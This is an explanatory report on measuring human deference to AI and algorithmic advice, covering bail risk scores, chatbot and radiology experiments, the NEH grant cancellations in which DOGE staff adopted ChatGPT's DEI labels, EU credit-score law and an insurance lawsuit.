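The measured weight people give to advice also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose one forecaster starts 100 units from the advice and moves 20 towards it, while another starts 10 units away and moves all 10. Their weights on the advice are 0.2 and 1, so the mean is 0.6. A pooled least-squares estimate, which gives more influence to large gaps, is about 0.21. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used pooled estimates in a forecasting experiment where some participants saw recommendations from both a personal AI system and a company's. Those participants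 gave roughly a third of the weight to their own initial forecast and about two-thirds to the two systems together.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people switch their answers after seeing the AI's advice. The rate depends on whether they divide by all cases or only by those in which the person first disagreed with the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If they had first disagreed with the algorithm in 35% of cases, for example, they would have switched to its answer in 20% of those disagreements.

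Asking people for an initial answer may change the result. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and at work many would never have formed one before reading the AI's. Comparing separate groups, one with AI advice and one without, avoids this problem but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

### Risk scores in court and at a hotline

The best evidence from real institutions concerns statistical risk scores that are older than language models. These scores come from fairly simple formulas, so the size of their effects may not carry over to chatbots. But officials received a score in nearly every case, so researchers can see how much the scores' influence varies while use stays nearly constant.

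A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and even this effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Because Stevenson compared periods before and after the law rather than randomly chosen cases, other changes at the time could have affected the result. But the study covered a long enough period to show the effect fading, which a trial lasting a few months would have missed.

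In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these risk scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, with data from 1,891 first hearings.

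*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for how often a judge's decisions matched an AI tool's recommendations. They matched in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points out of a possible 30.1, which gives a deference rate of about 19%, though the data are consistent with rates from about 6% to 32%. The 19% is a net figure. If seeing the recommendation sometimes led the judge to decide against it, it changed more decisions than the 19% implies.

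This influence was not visible in the total number of people facing bail. The judge imposed signature bonds in 705 cases with the assessment and in 705 without it, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect. But where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed bail in 52% of cases with the assessment and 43% without it. Where it recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed bail in 11% of cases with the assessment and 15% without it. The assessment probably led some people to face bail and others to avoid it, but these shifts cancelled out in the total.

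The judge had good reason to resist the tool's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that they did not significantly improve decisions, and that following the tool alone would probably have led to worse ones, with bail set more often for people who would not have committed a crime if released. The judge could also read a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

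In a third case, De-Arteaga and colleagues had data on 11,802 referrals to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline from before and after the county introduced its tool. Staff were free to decide on all of them. As in Dane County, the overall rate hardly changed, with staff investigating about 45% of referrals in both periods, perhaps because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But among the highest-risk cases, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, which is 13 of a possible 42 percentage points, or about 31%.

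When the software fault gave a high-risk case a low score, staff investigated the case about as often as they would have if the software had shown the correct score, even when the displayed score for the child's risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

How the tool changed decisions is still unclear, since a low score did not deter staff from the high-risk cases. They may have learned from working with the tool to look for the same warning signs in the original records.

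| Setting | How widely officials received the score | Cases studied | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail hearings | The law required judges to consider it | More than 1 million | Slightly more releases, then a return towards old habits |
| Dane County bail hearings | Every even-numbered case | 1,891 | About 19% of the possible shift towards the recommendation |
| Allegheny County hotline | 92.5% of referrals | 11,802 | About 31% of the possible shift, among the highest-risk cases |

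A usage count would be close to 100% for Kentucky, the hotline and the half of Dane County's cases that came with an assessment. The effect on decisions ranged from a small change that later faded up to nearly a third of the largest possible change. These figures measure different outcomes, so their order means little, but near-universal use clearly did not lead people to defer to the advice almost every time.

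Individual officials also differ. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The researchers added details from case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. This improved the model's predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm and worsened them for the others. The successful judges may therefore have been better at using information the algorithm lacked. Sentencing research cited in the same review looks less reassuring, because a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

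### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot is confidently wrong. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. This differs from using a calculator for one step of a problem, which leaves the person in control of the reasoning.

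The first experiment had 359 participants, who answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation each time.

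Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the deference rate, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Participants consulted the faulty chatbot on about 53 of every 100 questions. If they would have got 45.8% of those right alone, they would have given about 24 correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 14 answers in 100, so the chatbot turned roughly 59% of those 24 into wrong answers. The true rate may be higher, because people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot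 less, and those who did consult it may have been weaker at the puzzles.

A rate of 59% would still be a large effect for advice that participants could check with simple arithmetic. Access to the chatbot also increased average confidence, which was 77% with it and 65% without, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

Another of the experiments had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about the research, presents this as an optimistic finding.

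The rewards and feedback may have improved people's reasoning without making them less deferential to the chatbot. On a puzzle people answered without AI, the rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles with a faulty chatbot, they raised it from 30.7% to 45.5%. The faulty chatbot therefore reduced correct answers by about 28% among people without rewards and feedback, and by about 29% among people with them. These estimates are rough, since each participant answered only one question without the chatbot, but they suggest that people rejected more wrong answers mainly because more of them had worked out the right one.

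In one experiment, a 30-second time limit had little effect on how often people followed the faulty chatbot. Those who consulted it followed its advice 72% of the time under the limit and 75% of the time without one. The limit did make them worse at the puzzles.

These questions all had a single right answer and low stakes, and participants did not know that the chatbot would often be wrong. The experiments show that people can easily give up a correct answer, but they did not measure how often people do so in decisions about a mortgage or a diagnosis.

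### Doctors and AI suggestions

Radiologists' expertise only partly protected them from wrong advice in a study of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

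| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists could have followed up to 80% of the wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones up to 55%. The actual rates may be lower, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong rating. Every case came with a suggestion, so the drop in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. The suggestions were also ratings without the fluent explanations that a language model would provide.

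*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with a similar gap, run in Pakistan in summer 2025. The trial compared doctors who received some erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors who received only correct ones. This isolates the effect of the errors, but measuring how much the model changed the doctors' decisions overall would also require a group that received no recommendations.

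Other trials found that doctors made too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. If the doctors had adopted all its answers, their scores should have risen far more. Either they seldom asked it the right questions or they kept to their own views when its answers differed.

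Written cases also leave out the pressure of a patient waiting for an answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. Its trial gave doctors AI suggestions by voice during simulated consultations, while they were still forming hypotheses. Advice this early could shape which questions a doctor asks, and comparing first and final diagnoses would not measure that influence.

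In a trial of real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They treat this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

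The notes make wholesale copying unlikely, but PreA's advice could still have changed individual decisions without changing the totals, for example by leading doctors to order a scan for one patient and skip it for another. In Dane County, the number of signature bonds was identical with and without the assessment even though individual decisions had changed. The classifier looked for patterns in the notes and might have detected some such changes, but it could not show what each doctor would have done for the same patient without PreA.

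### Liked advice and lost doubts

People can value an AI's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much to donate to charity after talking with a language model, after talking with another person, or without any advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups, but participants' ratings of how much the advice had changed their minds differed between human and AI advisers. A survey of users would have recorded that difference in ratings, even though it did not appear in the donations.

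This result does not show that people resisted an AI that urged them to be generous, because the model may have pushed less than its own answers would suggest. When the researchers asked it directly what it would do, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but they found that this attitude did not carry over to its conversations. Estimating deference requires knowing what the adviser recommended to each person as well as what the person did.

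AI advice can also affect whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that seeing AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The experiment used questions chosen because the AI almost always got them wrong, so it does not show whether advice that is usually right has the same effect.

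Experiments that force a yes-or-no answer would miss cases where AI advice leads someone to decide when they would otherwise have asked for more information. Suppose a benefits officer would normally have marked ten applications "needs more information", but refuses all ten after reading the AI's recommendations. The AI changed ten decisions even though the officer never held an opposing view, and the applicants lost the chance to send further documents.

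### Influence that builds up over years

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether deference grows with habit. In Kentucky, the influence of risk assessment on judges faded, so deference does not always grow. But those judges had long experience of setting bail and could easily set aside the tool's recommendations.

AI can also weaken the skills people need to disagree with it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it.

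Such a loss could distort later experiments. Suppose a doctor who once recognised 80% of tumours alone now recognises 60%, after years of relying on an AI that finds 90%. A trial that randomises the AI today would show an improvement of 30 percentage points, but the improvement over the doctor's original ability is only 10 points. Researchers could avoid this by randomly choosing some doctors or offices to go without the tool for several years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on people who use an algorithm repeatedly.

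### Decisions made before the experiment starts

An experiment that randomises advice treats the available options as fixed. In Dane County, the formula behind the recommendation reflected how much risk the county would tolerate. If officials changed the formula to recommend cash bail for more people, and the judge followed it as often as before, the measured deference rate would stay at 19% while more people faced cash bail. The officials would have gained influence over the outcome, but the experiment would measure only the judge's response to each recommendation.

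Researchers could study agenda control by randomising the options instead. For example, they could give some recruiters a shortlist chosen by AI and others a shortlist drawn at random from the qualified applicants. A separate panel would read every file carefully, which would show how often the AI's shortlist left out the applicant the panel preferred.

Institutions may also reorganise around a tool once they adopt it. The Dane County experiment varied only whether the judge received a risk assessment. Some of the judge's information about a person's job and family came from an earlier interview with a paralegal. If the county decided that a risk score made these interviews unnecessary, the judge would have less reason to depart from the recommendation in every later case. This change would affect cases with and without a score, so to measure its effect researchers would have to randomise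 whole courts and follow them through their budget and staffing decisions.

### Deference that people would endorse

People can sometimes best get what they want by following an AI's advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants with access to it still averaged about 51% correct across both kinds of question, compared with 46% for those without it. If they had behaved the same way with a more or less accurate chatbot, access would have helped them whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. Someone who understood this could reasonably decide to rely on the chatbot, even though doing so would sometimes lead them to abandon a correct answer.

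This calculation depends on the task. People usually get these puzzles wrong on their own, and each puzzle has an answer that everyone would accept once they saw the proof. Decisions such as how much to give to charity or whether to leave a job have no such answer. Researchers studying those decisions could ask people afterwards whether they still endorse their choice, preferably after telling them what similar people chose without advice.

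Interviews suggest that people judge AI more by what it has added to their lives than by how often it is right. Beacock and colleagues interviewed and observed daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. One business owner relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She continued to use chatbots because one had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student who received a false figure while seeking investment advice was also not deterred, and said he had never trusted the chatbot.

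Their continued use is evidence against treating all reliance as a loss of control. But Beacock and colleagues warn that people who feel more capable may not become more capable in the long run, and some of the users shared that concern. One valued the help with data analysis but said he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

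## Court records that reconstruct who decided

A lawsuit can sometimes show who made a particular decision that has already taken effect. Experiments can't, because they estimate how advice changes decisions on average. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's emails, drafts and spreadsheets, and can question witnesses under oath before trial in *depositions*. This process, called *discovery*, can uncover what people did between receiving an AI system's output and acting on it.

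One such lawsuit concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received notices cancelling grants worth over $100 million in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual scholars sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* traces the cancellations from the first spreadsheet to the final notices.

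### From a spreadsheet to a notice

Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any at this stage.

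On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had never administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still to be paid out. The NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings the next day.

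Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted short descriptions of the projects to ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The 1,162 descriptions fill rows 2 to 1,163 of his spreadsheet.

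ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum because its planned exhibition would be "inclusive", and for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would contribute to understanding Roman history. It also answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, but its explanation only summarised the project.

Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH's ratings to make the final lists. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, a cancellation rate of about 97%. They also cancelled hundreds of grants that nobody had labelled as DEI, so this rate does not measure how often they accepted ChatGPT's answers.

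Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April, he emailed Fox to argue that grants should continue where the explanation made clear that the project had no DEI component, but added that "either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency's email system. On 3 April, Fox told McDonald that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out.

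McMahon reproduces a version of the notice, which gives several reasons for cancellation, including the president's agenda and failure to comply with the grant's terms. It mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could not have learned from it how DOGE had chosen their grants. One recipient, the English professor Elizabeth Kadetsky, alleges that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on the book it was funding. DOGE cancelled her $60,000 grant a month before it was due to start.

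### 1,162 prompts among billions

These prompts would make up a tiny share of any count of ChatGPT use. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day. If Fox submitted each description in a separate message, all on one day, his prompts would have been about one in 2.2 million of that total. He sent them a few months earlier, when there was less traffic, but even with half as many messages the share would be only about one in 1.1 million.

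More detailed usage data would not have made the case stand out either. Under OpenAI's categories, a question about whether a project relates to DEI would probably count as "asking", as would a question about history homework. A classifier that rated autonomy might give each exchange a low score, because ChatGPT only had to answer yes or no and add a short explanation. And McDonald would have had no reason to answer yes to a survey question about whether his agency used AI to choose which grants to cancel.

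### The chair, the DOGE staff and ChatGPT

McDonald had formal authority over grants because Congress gave the power to award them to the NEH's chair, who must normally hear from a council of private citizens before approving or rejecting an application. McDonald's name was on the notices, and he testified that he "was the final decider". The government took the same position and described DOGE's role as advisory.

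McMahon concluded that McDonald had decided nothing except to let DOGE use his name. McDonald had tried to save some grants and failed. In his deposition, he disagreed with several of the DEI labels and could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. For example, he did not know why DOGE had kept a grant for 200 new entries in an online encyclopedia of Virginia. Other NEH officials also believed DOGE had made the decisions. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one grant holder that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

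Fox and Cavanaugh had control because McDonald believed they could go ahead without him. In the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe, a superior approves a proposal because the subordinate knows more. But Fox and Cavanaugh knew less about the grants than the agency's staff did, and McDonald objected to part of their proposal. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top" and would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald never withdrew permission to use his name, so nobody found out whether withdrawing it would have stopped the notices. McMahon took Fox's message to mean that DOGE would have gone ahead anyway.

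McMahon found that DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority" over the cancellations. They chose the search terms, wrote the prompt, compiled the lists, overruled the chair and sent the notices. No law gave DOGE power over NEH grants, and the executive orders the government cited gave it only an advisory role. McMahon therefore held that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). She also held that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. She ruled without a trial, which US courts may do only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter.

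The government also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, set the criterion and adopted the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. He defended some of the labels under oath, including one for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labour.

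McMahon wrote that when a government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. This rule determines who is responsible for a decision, but does not measure how much the AI affected it. An official who copied all of a system's answers without reading them would be fully responsible under this rule, even though the system's answers had settled every case.

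### How much ChatGPT's answers changed

Estimating ChatGPT's influence requires knowing which grants DOGE would have cancelled without it. ChatGPT's absurd answers suggest that it had a large influence, since someone who read the whaling museum's description would be unlikely to think of DEI. But DOGE might have cancelled the museum's grant anyway. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and the NEH official Adam Wolfson said that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were not looking only for DEI.

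McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants solely because of a DEI label, which leaves about 420 of the 1,477 cancelled grants without one. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so grants that were kept presumably had no label either. By this rough estimate, DOGE cancelled about 420 of 460 unlabelled grants, or 91%.

If DOGE would have cancelled 91% of the labelled grants even without their labels, the labels changed the outcome for only about 90 of the 1,057. In Dahl's terms, the labels' power over each of these grants was about 0.09, the difference between a 91% and a 100% chance of cancellation. Some of the labels may have come from the NEH's own ratings, in which case ChatGPT's share of that power would be smaller.

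This does not contradict McMahon's finding that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants because of the label. She ruled on why DOGE acted, and people can act for one reason even when another would have led them to do the same thing. The estimate is also uncertain, because the labelled and unlabelled grants covered different subjects. The grants that survived were largely for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

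ChatGPT may also have influenced the cancellations in a way the estimate leaves out, by supplying an explanation for each one. McDonald's email of 1 April objected only to cancellations whose explanations showed no connection with DEI. Without ready-made explanations for hundreds of other grants, he might have objected to more of them, or Fox and Cavanaugh might have needed more time.

### Chairs who usually followed their council

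Before 2025, NEH chairs accepted their council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, according to Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades. Someone who looked only at that rate might think the chairs had given up nearly all their authority.

But each application went through a panel of experts and a staff review before the council considered it. By then, many of the weaker ones had probably dropped out, so a chair who studied every file might have reached the same decisions. Wolfson said that chairs accepted the recommendations because they trusted this process. By law, chairs had to wait for the council's advice but could reject it.

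In some cases the council may still have had real authority, because a chair with hundreds of applications could not study them all. That would have been close to what Congress intended when it required the chair to seek the council's advice. A chair could also overrule the council, whereas DOGE ignored McDonald when he disagreed. His agreement rate would not show that he was ignored. If he had objected to 100 of the 1,477 cancellations and DOGE had gone ahead with all of them, he would still have agreed with DOGE 93% of the time.

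### What 3,700 documents revealed

McMahon's conclusion about who decided depended on discovery. Early in the case, in 2025, she temporarily blocked the cancellations because they probably violated free speech. But she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers. The government then produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the full record of the decision. None mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT.

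McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and allowed discovery. The government handed over about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. With this evidence, McMahon decided the claim about DOGE's powers in the plaintiffs' favour.

| Question | Main evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was Fox looking for before he met NEH leaders? | His spreadsheet of search terms | Grants about subjects such as race, immigration and sexuality |
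| What did ChatGPT have to go on? | The spreadsheet of descriptions and answers | A short description of each project |
| Did Fox or Cavanaugh study the projects themselves? | Cavanaugh's deposition | No, they read only the descriptions |
| Could the chair save a grant? | McDonald's email of 1 April and Cavanaugh's deposition | No, Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation |
| Who issued the notices? | Depositions of Fox, McDonald and Wolfson | DOGE staff, in McDonald's name |

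Emails from the time carried more weight than later testimony. McDonald said in his deposition that he had made the final decision, but this conflicted with an email he had sent Fox the day before Fox carried out most of the cancellations, and McMahon believed the email. Officials who write to each other before a dispute begins have less reason to present themselves as in control, though they may still exaggerate or flatter.

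The spreadsheet was also unusually useful because it preserved ChatGPT's answers next to the descriptions Fox had submitted. Other evidence may have been lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for penalties over the lost messages, but McMahon refused, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them. In a case with fewer surviving emails, the same loss could have left it unclear who decided.

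The ruling covers only the cancelled grants. In 2025, McMahon dismissed separate claims about closed NEH offices and discontinued programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) reports that the scholarly associations were appealing that dismissal, with oral arguments due on 29 May 2026.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

European courts have faced a similar question about credit scores. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

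EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to start, continue or end a contract with someone.

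The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, two organisations can therefore be responsible for parts of the same outcome. The bank still decides whether to lend, but having a bank employee sign the refusal does not exempt the agency from the rules.

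Neither McMahon nor the EU court treated software as a decision-maker, but they assigned responsibility to organisations at different points in the process. DOGE set the criterion and adopted ChatGPT's answers, and McMahon held the government responsible as the user of the system. SCHUFA designed the score and sold it to lenders, and the EU court held that its scoring could count as a decision even though someone else acted on the score.

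The "draws strongly" standard is closer to a test of deference than any usage count, but it is hard to measure. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Like any agreement rate, this does not show how many of those applicants the banks would have refused anyway because of their income and debts. To measure the score's effect, a court would need evidence of what the bank would have done without it.

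### Disputed insurance denials

A US lawsuit over health insurance shows how much can remain uncertain before discovery is complete. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, for instance in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company used these estimates to override doctors' judgements and stop paying for care too early. They also alleged that it expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not.

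UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, while coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The ruling did not establish who had made the denials, because at that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true.

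The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The overall error rate would be 0.18% if the other 99,800 denials were all correct, and 90% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many of them may be too ill to do so.

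Even a reliable error rate would not show whether the program or a person had made the decisions, because an insurer's doctors could wrongly deny care without any software and a program could decide every case correctly. Evidence of a 1% target would be more useful, because it would show that staff had little freedom to depart from the prediction. That evidence would be stronger with records of what happened when staff departed from it, or with drafts in which a doctor recommended more care and a manager cut the stay back to the predicted length.

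### Which decisions reach a court

Lawsuits are not a random sample of decisions made with AI. The grant holders knew they had lost money, and more than 1,400 of them received nearly identical notices within a few days. They also had support from experienced organisations, and the guild and the individual scholars had private lawyers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A tenant rejected by a screening program may not know that a program was involved, and may be unable to afford a lawyer.

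The resulting bias could go in either direction. People may be more likely to sue when human control seems especially weak, which would make such cases overrepresented in court. But they cannot sue over AI involvement they never discover, and companies can settle before their internal documents become public. If 10 of 12 court rulings found that staff had simply adopted an AI system's output, it would not follow that staff do so in 83% of all decisions made with AI.

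A court also stops investigating once it has enough evidence to rule. McMahon had to determine whether DOGE had the power to cancel the grants and why it chose them, so she did not need to work out how many would have survived if Fox had not used ChatGPT.

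## What organisations report about their own decisions

Courts examine a few decisions after something has gone wrong, whereas surveys and interviews can cover many organisations before any dispute begins. But nobody checks the answers against emails, and a manager may describe the official procedure instead of what staff do.

### Asking who may decide

Before generative AI, economists asked manufacturers directly who made decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. They covered four decisions that either a plant manager or corporate headquarters could make: investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. For investment, they asked how much the plant manager could spend without headquarters' approval. They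 also asked whether workers or managers decided who did which tasks and how fast.

A spending limit measures formal authority, regardless of how much anyone uses a computer. If headquarters cuts a plant manager's limit from $50,000 to $5,000, the manager can no longer approve a $20,000 machine.

Bloom and colleagues expected two kinds of technology to have opposite effects. In their model, a worker who meets a problem either knows how to solve it or asks a manager, and both learning and asking cost money. The firm does best if workers learn the most common kinds of problem and pass on the exceptions. Its profit per worker is

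1 − (*a*·*z* + *w*) − *h*·(1 − *F*(*z*))·*M*,

where *z* is the share of all kinds of problem that the worker learns to solve, *F*(*z*) is the share of actual cases those kinds make up, *a* is the cost of learning, *w* is the worker's wage, *h* is the manager's time per question and *M* is the cost of a manager.

If *F*(*z*) is 2*z* − *z*², *a* and *h* are both 0.2, and *M* is 1, profit is highest when workers settle 75% of cases themselves. If software halves the worker's cost of learning, the most profitable share rises to 94%. If a better network instead cuts the cost of asking by a quarter, the share falls from 75% to 56%, because referring more cases upwards now raises profit.

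The survey results fitted the model. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which gives them easy access to company data. Workers had more autonomy where they had computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had data networks. Most of this evidence is correlational, but Bloom and colleagues also predicted whether a firm had ERP software from its distance to the birthplace of SAP, which made the first major ERP system. Distance should affect how early a firm heard of the software more than how much it trusted its plant managers. The results became stronger when they used this method.

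Generative AI could shift decisions toward plant managers or toward headquarters. A plant manager who can ask a model to explain a cash-flow forecast needs headquarters less. Headquarters can use the same model to condense reports from 40 plants into two pages and make the decisions itself. An AI agent might also make the decision without either of them, a possibility the 2014 model does not include. A count of AI users would not distinguish between these three cases.

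The main official surveys of 2025 and 2026 do not ask how much authority firms give AI to make decisions. The US Census Bureau asks whether firms use AI and in which functions, and Eurostat asks which AI technologies they use. Either office could add a question such as "What is the largest payment that software can make without a person's approval?" Today, a firm that would answer $0 and one that would answer $20,000 both count as adopters. The answers would still cover only formal authority. A firm could truthfully answer $0 if a manager must approve every payment, even if that manager approves 600 a week without opening them.

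### Approval and staffing at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes how companies reorganised work but does not measure decision rights. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) points out that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose the companies for their range. The study can therefore show how authority moves inside a company but not how often this happens.

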